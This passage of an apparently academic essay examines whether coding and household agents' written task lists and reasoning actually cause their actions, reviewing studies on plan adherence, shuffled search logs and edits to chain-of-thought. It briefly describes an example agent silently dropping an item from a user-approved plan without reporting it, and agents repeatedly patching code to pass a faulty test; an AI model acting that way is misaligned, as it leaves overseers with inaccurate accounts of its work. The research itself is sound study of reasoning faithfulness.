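where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the number remaining. Each log recorded the squares in the order that A* reached and explored them, along with these two numbers. Because the format is exact, a program could check every line that a model wrote.

Some models learned from mazes paired with the correct search log and route. For others, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the logs, so that each maze came with the log of a search through a different maze, followed by the correct route through the maze itself. The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which each model found a valid route.

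| Training mazes | Logs in training | Mazes of the same kind | Cave-like mazes of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Shuffled | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Randomly placed walls | Shuffled | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on shuffled logs never wrote a valid log for the maze they were solving, but they did about as well as the others or considerably better. The models trained on correct logs also sometimes gave a valid route with an invalid log. After further training that rewarded only correct routes, the model trained on mazes with randomly placed walls improved its accuracy on such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

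This undermines an easy defense of premise 2. If an agent does worse when an engineer removes its written plan, that shows that the text helps, but not that its *meaning* does. Writing a log also raised the shuffled models' accuracy from about 10% to over 80%, even though their logs described the wrong maze.

The experiment doesn't show that models generally ignore what their text means, though. In the shuffled data, a log's content was useless for finding the route, so a model was likely to learn not to depend on it. A model trained on correct logs could still be using them. The validity test was also strict, since one illegal step made the whole log invalid. An A* log records a search that comes before the answer, whereas an agent's list concerns actions it will take later, with new observations in between. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results with a pretrained eight-billion-parameter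 model, so the effect isn't limited to models that have never learned English. But they claim only that such text need not have a meaning people can interpret, and accept that it sometimes may.

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, goes further and urges people to stop describing this text as "thinking". They argue that when a model writes "aha", the next forward pass differs from the last only in having one more token as input, whereas a person who says "aha" may have had a sudden change of mind. They make an exception for tool calls, which must have a meaning outside the model because other software acts on them. That exception covers only part of a task list. When the date-parser agent calls its list tool, the software needs the right tool name and a status such as "pending", but it will store any text as the item's description,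 whether that is "Rewrite the pattern that recognises dates" or a row of dots.

### Programs and directions

Even if the agent uses what the sentences mean, it may not use them as people usually imagine. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, describes a view common in cognitive science, on which plans come before actions and prescribe them at any level of detail. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, acknowledge Suchman's influence and contrast two ways of using a plan. On the *plan-as-program* view, a simple mechanism performs each step as written, so only the planner needs to be intelligent. On the *plan-as-communication* view, using a plan is like following directions in ordinary language, and the user treats the plan as one resource among others in deciding what to do.

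Their main example is a one-sentence set of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. Three people who didn't know the area followed it without trouble, although it left out that one of the streets had no sign near the junction and that they would have to go around a fence. "Left up the hill" was clear enough because only one hill was visible from there. In recordings of people playing video games together, Agre and Chapman found that a player told to turn left often turned right first, for instance to shoot a monster behind a door, and neither player regarded this as disobedience.

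The date-parser agent treats its list much more like directions than like a program. A simple mechanism couldn't carry out item two, "Read the parser and find the cause". This makes it harder to claim that the list is explicit, because Agre and Chapman hold that working out what a plan requires in a particular situation can take any amount of interpretation, and an explicit representation is not supposed to need that. On a strict reading, no plan in ordinary language would qualify as explicit.

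The best answer is to distinguish understanding a step from working out how to carry it out. Someone can understand "take the first right" immediately and still have to decide whether a driveway counts. Likewise, the agent may understand item two at once but need several tool calls to find the cause. The distinction isn't perfect, because nobody can tell which hill "the hill" is until they get there. But plans in BDI systems also contain subgoals that the program works out later. If that made a plan inexplicit, many BDI plans wouldn't count as explicit, even though BDI systems provide the clearest example of explicit plans.

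Agre and Chapman also suggest that using one's own plan is much like using someone else's. The resemblance is especially close for an agent whose context has been cleared, because the new session relies on the file for whatever the earlier session decided, just as the visitors to Boston relied on Agre's directions.

### Four kinds of list

*A structured list that code carries out.* Suppose the model writes its repair plan as a series of entries, each with a tool name, a file name and a note in English. A *router*, a few lines of ordinary code in the scaffold, takes each entry in turn and runs the named tool on the named file. This list passes because it is a distinct state with ordered steps that the router can use without further interpretation. It is close to a pure case of a plan as a program. The English notes do not pass, because the router skips them and would edit a file even if the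 note beside that edit were "Leave this file alone".

The list is an explicit representation for the router. Cummins points out that when a computer runs a chess program from a disk, the stored instructions are representations for the interpreter that reads them, not for the resulting chess player. Similarly, a model that the router calls to perform one step may have no access to the list. If engineers instead built the sequence into the scaffold's code, the scaffold would carry out the steps without consulting a list, even if the manual described those steps.

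A prose list that the model rereads can count as a set of directions if it changes what the model would have done out of habit, and does so because of what the sentences mean. The model may still reorder the steps or replace one after learning something new, as people do with directions. A feature list that a fresh session reads after a context reset is a good candidate, and a stronger one than a list the model has just written for a routine repair.

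A task list is not a represented plan for the agent if the scaffold sends it to the user's screen but keeps it out of the model's context. Earlier items may have influenced later ones while the model was writing them, but the finished list has no further effect unless a person or another program passes it back. The case is harder when the list stays in the context but makes no difference to what the agent does. The model processes the list's tokens at every step, so in one sense it rereads the list constantly, but it doesn't consult the list in the sense that premise 2 requires, and the transcript may not show this.

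*A model may use a text without using its ordinary meaning.* The shuffled A* logs are an example. They are distinct and readable, and the models do far better with them than without any log, but they do not explicitly represent a search through the maze at hand. Such text might still represent something else to the model, in a code that nobody else knows. If it represented a plan in that code, then on Kirsh's account the model could have an explicit plan, but not the one on the page. If a task list worked this way, a programmer who deleted item four might well change what the agent did without preventing the edit that item four described.

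## Whether agents carry out the plans they are given or write

The date-parser agent carried out three of the four items on its list and dropped the other without mentioning it. Whether this counts against calling the list a plan depends on what a plan is supposed to do for the agent that has it. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why people form intentions about the future instead of making each decision as it comes up. He answers that deliberation takes time and that people need to coordinate with each other and with their own later activities.

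Bratman's example is his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. It settles what he will do, so when the time comes he acts on it without deciding again. Until then, because he intends to fly, he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. His plans also rule out some options, such as the afternoon limousine, because he has arranged to meet an old friend then. And he won't reconsider the intention every time he learns something new, because a plan under constant review would save no thought and nobody could rely on it.

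An agent's task list could play each of these roles. If the date-parser list settled what to do, the agent would go on to item three, "Add a test for dates with two-digit years", without asking whether the test was a good idea. The same item would lead the agent to reason about means, such as which file to put the test in. Item four, "Rewrite the pattern that recognises dates", would rule out replacing the parser with someone else's library, so the agent wouldn't spend time comparing libraries. The agent would keep the list after an irrelevant surprise, such as a warning about an outdated package, but would revise it after discovering that the pattern was fine.

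*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this account into a belief-desire-intention architecture for a machine. A *compatibility filter* discards options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, unless they trigger a *filter override*, which makes the agent reconsider the plan. How easily the override is triggered determines where the agent falls in the trade-off that Rao and Georgeff describe, between constant reconsideration and sticking to an outdated decision.

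Coding agents rarely have a component like this, though some scaffolds give the list more support than others. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a scaffold that shows the model its current plan before every turn and instructs it to keep exactly one item in progress. If the model hasn't made a plan on the first turn, the scaffold inserts a reminder. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a scaffold that copies the steps of an approved plan into a to-do list and uses code to ensure that only one task at a time has the status "doing". This rule applies only to the labels, so a model could mark "Add a test" as "doing" and then edit something else.

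Researchers can measure *plan adherence*, which is how closely an agent's actions match the steps of its plan, whatever the reason for the match, but they can't directly observe most of the roles Bratman gives to plans.

### Plans that designers supply

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, on bug reports and other issues from real projects. SWE-agent's designers put a four-phase plan in the prompt: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test that fails, patch the code, and validate the patch with new tests. Nothing in the scaffold enforces this plan. Liu and colleagues ran four models under eight settings: the standard plan, no plan, two plans with a phase removed, two with a phase added, one with the patch moved before the reproduction, and the standard plan repeated every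 five steps.

To score a run, a program assigns each action to a phase. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan and R the set of phases that occur in the run. Liu and colleagues then calculate three fractions:

- coverage = |Φ ∩ R| / |Φ|, the share of the planned phases that occur at all;
- order = k / |Φ|, where k is the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances are in the planned order;
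- fidelity = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ R|, which falls when the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan.

The overall score, which they call plan compliance, is the geometric mean of the three:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In two of their examples, the agent fails to fix the bug. In the first, it goes through all four phases but starts with reproduction before navigating. Coverage and fidelity are both 1. The phases N, R, P and V first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10, so only R, P and V are in the right order, and order is 3/4. Compliance is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91. In the second, the agent navigates, patches the code and submits its work. Coverage and order are both 2/4 and fidelity is 1, so compliance is 0.25^(1/3), or about 0.63.

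These scores give agents more credit than they appear to, since an agent that read a few files and gave up would still score about 0.40. The date-parser agent scores 0.83 if we treat the four items of its revised list as phases.

The models differed in how closely they followed the standard plan. Devstral-small, a coding model, kept closely to the phases and their order but also ran the project's existing tests, which weren't in the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easier bugs and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but left out parts of it, and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest adherence. Successful runs adhered significantly more than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but the other two models showed no clear relationship between adherence and success.

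Adherence to a plan is weak evidence that the plan controls an agent's behaviour. When Devstral-small was given no plan, most of its runs still went through navigation, reproduction, patching and validation in that order, with some other activity in between. It had presumably learned this routine in training. Someone who saw only the runs with a plan would have credited the prompt with behaviour that mostly occurs without it.

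Liu and colleagues provide better evidence by altering the plan's text. When they removed only the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than they did with no plan. Neither prompt asked the models to reproduce bugs, so the three remaining phases seem to have steered them away from something they would otherwise have done. Both models also fixed notably fewer bugs. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan can be worse than none.

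The models followed the reordered plan only in part. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching, as instructed, but it tended to skip reproduction anyway. Devstral-small kept reproducing bugs before it patched them. Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, but adherence improved only for DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan least closely of the models Liu and colleagues tested, yet its performance fell the most when they removed the plan. They infer that a plan can help a model's reasoning even when the model doesn't follow it properly. If so, a text can influence what an agent does without the agent carrying it out.

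DeepSeek-R1's results aren't the best evidence for this, however, because almost any change to the prompt disrupted the model. When the only change was an added final phase for summarizing the edits, it produced malformed tool calls in 413 cases. Liu and colleagues attribute its worse results without a plan to less focused reasoning that ended too early, but the unfamiliar prompt may explain some of the decline. The reminders are better evidence for the same conclusion, since three models did better with them without following the plan more closely.

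When Liu and colleagues repeated the standard-plan runs three times, the results differed significantly between repetitions, though the main patterns held among the bugs whose outcome was stable. Adherence was 13% lower on average on a newer and harder set of bugs, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, but that comparison used only 31 bugs.

### Plans that the model writes

SWE-agent's plan came from its designers, and a model might treat its own plans differently. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares three conditions. In *flat ReAct*, the model has no plan and chooses one action at a time. In *Plan+ReAct*, the model first writes a plan, which stays in its context while it chooses actions the same way. In *planning-as-routing*, the model names a form of plan, and the scaffold's code then makes the model work in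 that form.

The plans take four forms. A *predefined* plan is a fixed list that the model can't revise. With a *sequential* plan, the model carries out one step, looks at the result and may revise the remaining steps. With a *hierarchical* plan, a coordinating process divides the task into subgoals and passes them to workers. With *search*, the model writes up to four competing plans, each one runs from a fresh start, and a model acting as judge picks the best attempt.

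Oota and colleagues tested three smaller models from 2026 on household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and software repair (SWE-bench Verified). For the Plan+ReAct runs, a rule-based program checked whether the agent had attempted every checkable step of its plan in the stated order, allowing other actions in between. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, as a range across the three models.

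| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 | 4–11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 | 0–4 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 | 5–33 |

Agents thus departed from most of their plans on three of the four sets of tasks, and preservation mostly fell as plans grew longer. Part of that fall is expected, because a longer plan has more steps at which an agent can depart from it. An agent with an independent 85% chance of carrying out each step would complete a five-step plan 44% of the time and a ten-step plan 20% of the time. The drop on ALFWorld is much steeper, but agents there had at most 24 actions per task, so some may have run out of actions before finishing their plans.

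The percentages are shaky. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and the program agreed with them at κ = 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two people agreed with each other at only 0.35, so it isn't clear what the right answers were. Some statements in the paper also don't match its table. Oota and colleagues write that 22–45% of runs preserved the plan on the three sets of tasks other than WebArena, but the table includes a figure of 12%. For WebArena, they write 66–69%, with plans averaging under four steps, but the table gives 42–68% and plans of five to seven steps.

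Having a plan in the context made little difference to success. Plan+ReAct did better than flat ReAct in six of the twelve pairings of a model with a set of tasks, and worse in the other six. Success often rose when code enforced the plan's form, most of all on ALFWorld, where DeepSeek-V4 went from 0.48 to 0.92. The 0.92 comes from the search form, in which the agent gets more than three attempts on average, so the increase doesn't show how much an agent gains by sticking to its plan. The next table gives the fraction of ALFWorld tasks that each model completed in each condition.

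| Condition | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| No plan, three attempts and a judge | 0.53 | 0.66 | not tested |
| Plan in the context | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Code enforces a predefined plan | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Code enforces a sequential plan | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Code enforces a hierarchical plan | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Code enforces search | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

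Three attempts without a plan leave DeepSeek-V4 well below 0.92, so extra attempts can't explain the whole gain. The predefined form is the purest test of sticking to a plan, because it adds almost nothing except the requirement to do the listed steps in order. But it helped DeepSeek-V4 only a little and Qwen3.6 hardly at all. Gemma 4 improved enormously, though from a very low base, so it may have needed help with the ordinary loop more than with planning. Most of the gain for the other two models came from forms that also add replanning, a division of labour or competing attempts. The hierarchical and search forms also generally use more computation.

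Even with enforcement, agents often succeeded without finishing their plans. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed 84% of tasks with hierarchical plans but carried out every planned step in only 37%. On software repair, where hierarchical plans were the most successful kind, its plans averaged nearly 14 steps, and the agent completed about two of them before its budget ran out. It still fixed 44% of the bugs, so the plans' usefulness did not depend on the agent carrying them out in full.

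The models were also poor at choosing a form of plan. DeepSeek-V4 completed 72% of ALFWorld tasks when it chose the form itself, and Oota and colleagues calculated that it would have done no worse if the same choices had been shuffled at random among the tasks. The models generally preferred certain forms but showed no reliable sign of fitting the form to the task. This is relevant to selection, the condition that a system picks its plan by comparing expected outcomes.

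### Whether the plans would work

An agent can follow a plan perfectly and still fail because the plan was impossible. To test for this, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, described tasks to models in English while keeping a hidden formal version of each task. The formal version specifies which actions are possible in each state s and what they lead to, written γ(s, a). A plan a₁, …, a_T is *valid* if every action is possible when its turn comes, so that each new state is

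sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

and the final state s_T satisfies the goal. A program can check this exactly, with no need for a human or a model to judge.

There were 50 tasks, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and finding beds for hospital patients. Ten were impossible, such as one in which the only truck in the destination city was missing. *Offline*, a model had to write out a complete plan or declare that none existed. *Online*, it acted one step at a time through tools, some of which let it inspect the current state. A single impossible action ended the online attempt.

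GPT-4o with reasoning text had the best offline result, solving 78% of the solvable tasks. GPT-4o also had the best online result, 40%. All four models did worse online, which is odd, because Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that acting online should never be harder for an agent with enough steps. Such an agent can read the task description, write the same plan it would have written offline, and then carry it out. Their agents had enough steps to do this but mostly didn't.

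The agents also checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, and about two-thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks ended in an impossible action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents are overconfident, committing to individual actions before they have a complete plan, based on beliefs they seldom check. They compare these agents with "bold" agents, a term from earlier research for agents that execute plans without stopping to reconsider. The comparison fits the lack of checking, but bold agents have a plan to follow, while these agents may act without a complete one.

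Across both settings, the models recognised an impossible task in 32 of 360 attempts, or 9%. Bratman holds that it is irrational to intend something while believing that one can't do it, so an agent that discovers its goal is impossible has to reconsider. It is likelier that the models didn't realise the tasks were impossible than that they broke this rule, because they did about as badly offline, where they had no course of action under way to persist in.

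This study deliberately used older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each), none of them trained for long reasoning. Newer models write far better plans. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new planning problems in a formal language and checked every plan with a program. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. In results added later, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of three conventional planning programs solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the meaningful names. Some of the models' valid plans had hundreds of steps.

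GPT-4o's low success rate therefore doesn't show how well current models can plan. But Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether models could write plans. The models had no tools and never acted, so the results don't show whether a model that can write a valid 200-step plan would follow it while acting. The studies that did measure adherence used GPT-5 mini, two older DeepSeek models and various small ones, but none of the leading models of late 2026. Those models might adhere more closely, because they make fewer mistakes and lose track less easily. They might also write fewer plans, as Anthropic's newer models do when they work through several steps without a task list.

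### When an agent should depart from its plan

Low adherence isn't always a fault. Liu and colleagues found bugs that each model fixed only when it had no plan. In the cases they inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept patching the code to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. Some of these fixes may have come from memory, since the models could have seen the bugs in training. Even so, an agent that suspects its test is wrong should stop trying to pass it.

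Bratman's account helps to separate good departures from a plan from bad ones. Suppose someone arrives at the theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering might lead to a better evening, but it takes time and may upset other arrangements. Bratman concludes that it is worthwhile only if the benefit of changing the plan would outweigh the time and disruption involved in reconsidering. People can't calculate this each time, so they rely on habits, which can be reasonable even if they sometimes give the wrong result. By this standard, GPT-5 mini's habit of skipping reproduction on easy bugs may be sensible.

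The date-parser agent was right to replace item four, because it had just discovered that the pattern wasn't the problem. But it shouldn't have left out item three, since nothing it had learned made that test less useful. An adherence score can't distinguish justified departures from unjustified ones. The agent would still have scored 0.83 if it had skipped item three because it found that the project already had such a test.

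Bratman's case for stability may also apply less strongly to these agents than to people. A person has to stop doing something else to reconsider a plan, whereas a language model processes its whole context at every step, so taking new information into account requires little extra computation. Working out a complete alternative does take more tokens, but an agent that can do this with little computation has less reason to keep an old plan.

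A more radical objection comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that planning is simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment. On Bratman's view, forming an intention ends deliberation about what to do and starts reasoning about how to do it. If planning is simulation, an agent settles both at once, and an intention can't come before the planning. An agent could then depart from an earlier plan without failing to plan, as AlphaZero does when it searches again after each move. This is a reasonable defence of an agent with low adherence, but it doesn't show that the agent's list is a plan, since the list would be at most one input to the simulation.

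The need for coordination remains even if reconsidering takes no effort. Someone who has approved a list expects the agent to follow it or report a change, and a new session that starts from a file depends on the file being right. The date-parser agent met this need for item four by updating the list before it made the edit, but it did not meet it for item three.

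## How experiments test whether written reasoning drives actions

An agent's actions can match its written plan perfectly even if the plan doesn't influence them, because both may come from an earlier decision. For example, the date-parser agent may have decided while reading the code to try the day-first format first, and only then written that step in its list. If so, it would have made the same edit without the list.

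To rule this out, experimenters intervene. They change the text, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the agent acts differently.

### Two routes to an action

The task context, which here includes the request, the code and the test results, can affect the action in two ways:

- the text route: context → text → action
- the bypass: context → action

In the text route, the model works something out, writes it down and acts on what it wrote. The context can also affect the action through a bypass that doesn't involve the written words. Both routes can be active at once.

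Let p(c, m) be the share of runs in which the agent takes a particular action when the experimenter supplies context c and text m. The effect of the text is the change in that share when the text changes and the context doesn't:

T = p(c, m) − p(c, m′)

The bypass effect is the change when the context changes and the text doesn't:

B = p(c, m) − p(c′, m)

Suppose the date-parser agent makes the day-first edit in 90% of runs when its own plan is in the context, and in 70% when the experimenter deletes the plan. When the experimenter instead substitutes a rival plan, to rewrite the pattern that recognises dates, the agent makes the day-first edit in 30% of runs.

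T is then 20 percentage points against no plan and 60 against the rival plan. The 20 points measure how much less often the agent would make the day-first edit without its plan. The 60 points measure how much its actions depend on which plan it has, which is closer to what the control condition requires. The programmer who edits a list to steer the agent also relies on this dependence. In the 30% of runs where the agent made the day-first edit despite the rival plan, something other than that plan must have produced the edit.

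We can't calculate B from these figures, because the context never changed. Suppose the experimenter also alters the parser so that the order of the formats is right and the pattern is wrong, then repeats all three conditions. The table shows how often the agent makes the day-first edit.

| What is wrong with the parser | Its original plan | No plan | Rival plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of formats | 90% | 70% | 30% |
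| Pattern | 65% | 15% | 5% |

B is 25 points under either plan. When the agent's plan suits its parser, it makes the day-first edit in 90% of runs with one parser and 5% with the other. That 85-point gap is the sum of T (60) and B (25). Changing the parser makes a difference of 55 points when there is no plan, so this imaginary agent relies much more on the code in that case.

This is why a small effect of deletion is hard to interpret. Someone who loses a shopping list may still buy most of the items, because they can remember or work out what they needed, but they might have bought exactly what was on the list if they had kept it.

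### Deleting or cutting short the text

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depended on their written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it, or replacing it with filler. Researchers now do the same with agents. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), an agent solved 57.5% of a set of abstract puzzles within two attempts when it had a scratchpad for its thoughts, and 51.75% when it didn't. The scratchpad helped, but the comparison can't show whether the thoughts or the extra computation caused the improvement.

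Deletion is more informative when experimenters delete selectively. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave two small models a folder of log files, some locked, and told them to archive the unlocked files and leave the locked ones alone. Every so often a background job switched a file's lock and announced which file it was, but not whether it was now locked, so the agent had to work this out from the history. When Qwen3-8B wrote no reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, the figure was about 2%, whether or not the scaffold kept the reasoning from earlier steps. But in episodes twice as long, keeping all the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

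An agent on a short task may need to write reasoning at each step without needing what it wrote earlier. Such an agent would gain little from keeping a plan from one step to the next.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, deleted an actual plan. They asked Llama-3.1-70B for a step-by-step plan early in a household task and let it carry on. Then they replayed the same actions and observations to the model with the plan and the request for it removed, and compared the activations h just before each action:

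contrast = 1 − cos(h with plan, h without plan)

A contrast of 0 means that the two sets of activations point in the same direction. Over 80 tasks, the contrast averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. Mehta and Datta warn against concluding from this drop that the model quickly stopped using its plan. The replay included the model's later thoughts, which may repeat parts of the plan and so could put some of it back into the version that was supposed to lack it. The two versions also differed in length and structure, and in another model, Qwen3, the contrast grew over time.

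In a separate test, they deleted most of the conversation, keeping only the instructions and the four latest messages. Success fell from 56.7% to 22.0%, and was 20.7% when they also kept the plan. They treat these figures as descriptive only, since the detailed records of the runs are lost. The result is still plausible, because a plan is of little use to an agent that no longer knows which steps it has done.

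The best evidence from deleting text comes from memory files. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that spent 30 hours exploring a simulated world and taking notes. The world contained enough blocks for two towers, but an agent could make more blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. When the experimenters erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, the number of towers it built fell from six to two on average, while its scores on three other goals didn't change. If losing text had simply confused the agent, those scores should have fallen too. However, the experimenters erased notes from only one agent's files, and those notes described know-how rather than a plan.

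Cutting reasoning short at many points can show when a decision forms. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key and unlock a door. They interrupted its reasoning at thousands of points and made it choose a direction immediately. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, and the most probable move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 99.87% of the 753 decisions where the text explicitly stated the choice, the most probable move had settled before that statement, usually by hundreds of tokens.

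A sentence that announces a decision therefore tends to come after the model has made it, which is the worry about the date-parser agent. But the model's preference formed while it was writing, so the earlier reasoning may well have helped produce that preference.

### Inserting an error

Inserting an error into the written reasoning makes it conflict with the context. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested whether an agent could pick the better action in each of 400 pairs of household actions. The agent chose correctly 86.5% of the time with its own reasoning, 80.75% with none, and 50.75% when the experimenters inserted a plausible argument for the worse action. As in the invented example, replacing the text with something misleading made a much larger difference than deleting it.

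This agent had received training meant to improve its judgement of actions. It picked the action that the bad argument favoured in 81.75% of cases before the training and 28.25% afterwards. The training may have made the agent less dependent on what it reads in its reasoning, or better at spotting bad arguments. An agent that rejects an argument because it is bad is responding to its content, so resistance to errors doesn't show that the written reasoning has no effect on its actions.

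Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, edited structured texts that resemble task lists more than free reasoning does. In one task, a model graded a chemistry answer by marking a list of statements true or false, each worth some points, and then gave a total. The researchers flipped some of the marks and asked for the total again. In another, the model traced a short program line by line and predicted its output, and the researchers changed a value in the trace. Each edited text implies exactly one correct result.

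Qwen3-32B gave a total consistent with its list in 85% of cases before the edits and 86% after. On the program traces, its consistency fell from 66% to 27%, and that of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, fell from 74% to 17%. The results probably differ because a model can predict a program's output directly from the code, without using the trace, whereas it is much harder to grade the answer without adding up the list.

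Somov and colleagues conclude that such texts are "influential context rather than stable causal mediators". Their main measure somewhat exaggerates this, because it counts a case as faithful only if the model was consistent both before and after the edit, which almost always gives a lower figure than requiring consistency once. A model is also arguably right to ignore a false line in a program trace. Still, two other results matter for anyone who wants to steer a model by editing its list. Models were generally more likely to follow an edit that introduced a mistake than one that corrected it. When the model handed the list to an external tool that worked out the result, the inconsistency largely disappeared.

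### Changing the wording

If an agent acts on the meaning of its plan, rewording the plan should not change what the agent does. Lanham and colleagues also tested this and found no sign that the benefit of reasoning depended on its exact phrasing. A model that ignores its plan will also pass this test, so paraphrase is useful only as a control alongside an edit that does change the meaning, such as replacing "day-first" with "month-first".

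Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, asked whether the content of ReAct's thoughts matters. A ReAct prompt contains worked examples with thoughts such as "Now I find a spraybottle. Next, I need to take it." The researchers reversed the order of the subtasks in these thoughts, or replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock phrase with no information about the task. The table gives the percentage of household tasks that each model completed.

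| Model | Original thoughts | Reversed order | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 42.5 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts has very little influence. That fits the results for the three OpenAI models, but Claude Opus, the best of the four with the original thoughts, lost almost half its successes with the placebo. The researchers also edited only the examples in the prompt, and the agents still wrote their own thoughts while they worked. The experiment therefore shows what the examples need to contain, but does not show whether an agent acts on its own thoughts.

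### Swapping in another text

A swap replaces the agent's text with text that points to a different action. Okcu and colleagues did this 396 times, placing reasoning from one position in the grid under the prompt for another. On average, the model then gave a probability of 60 to 67% to the move that fit the swapped-in reasoning, and 13 to 17% to the move it had originally made in the actual position.

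They also added a single sentence to the model's own reasoning, stating that its second-ranked move was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, it always switched to the move in the added sentence. When that probability was at least 95%, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the top-ranked move in only 9.6% of cases.

Mouseli and Moayedi came closer to measuring both T and B. They wrote pairs of histories for the log-file task that differed only in whether one file started out locked, had Qwen3-8B reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning. There were 114 pairs in which that file's lock never changed afterwards:

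- With the history in which the file was locked, the model never moved the file after its own reasoning, but did so in 43 pairs after the reasoning from the other history. The effect of the text was therefore 43 pairs out of 114.
- With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history altered whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs, so the bypass effect was close to zero.

When the model wrote no reasoning, it moved the unlocked file in 18 pairs and the locked one in 4. The history could evidently influence the action directly, but the reasoning overrode it. This is strong evidence that the written reasoning drives the action, but the effect doesn't hold everywhere. In a harder version, where the lock had changed once, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B, which seldom moved the file anyway. The coding agents whose designers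 gave them altered plans also followed those plans only in part.

Swapping an agent's text for a different one shows what the agent would do with the new text, but not whether its own text was necessary. A model that follows any instruction in its reasoning might still have chosen the same action without the original text.

### Resampling a sentence

Most of these edits put words into the model's reasoning that it would not have written there. The model might respond to such text, or disregard it, because it is strange. *Resampling* avoids this problem by letting the model write the replacement itself.

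Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, took 20 pieces of reasoning by a 14-billion-parameter model about hard mathematics problems. To test a sentence S, they backed up to the point just before it and had the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations in which a sentence with a different meaning replaced S, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that included S:

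importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It equals Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are each answer's probabilities under the first and second distributions. It is zero when the distributions are the same.

Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work were more important on this measure than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. When the model was interrupted and forced to answer, calculations had the largest effect instead. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation may be inevitable once the model has chosen an approach. Forcing an answer makes the calculation look important, because the model can't answer correctly before doing it, while resampling makes the sentence where the model chose the approach look important. For the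 same reason, Okcu and colleagues' interruptions may miss the influence of an early sentence whose consequences the model hasn't yet worked out.

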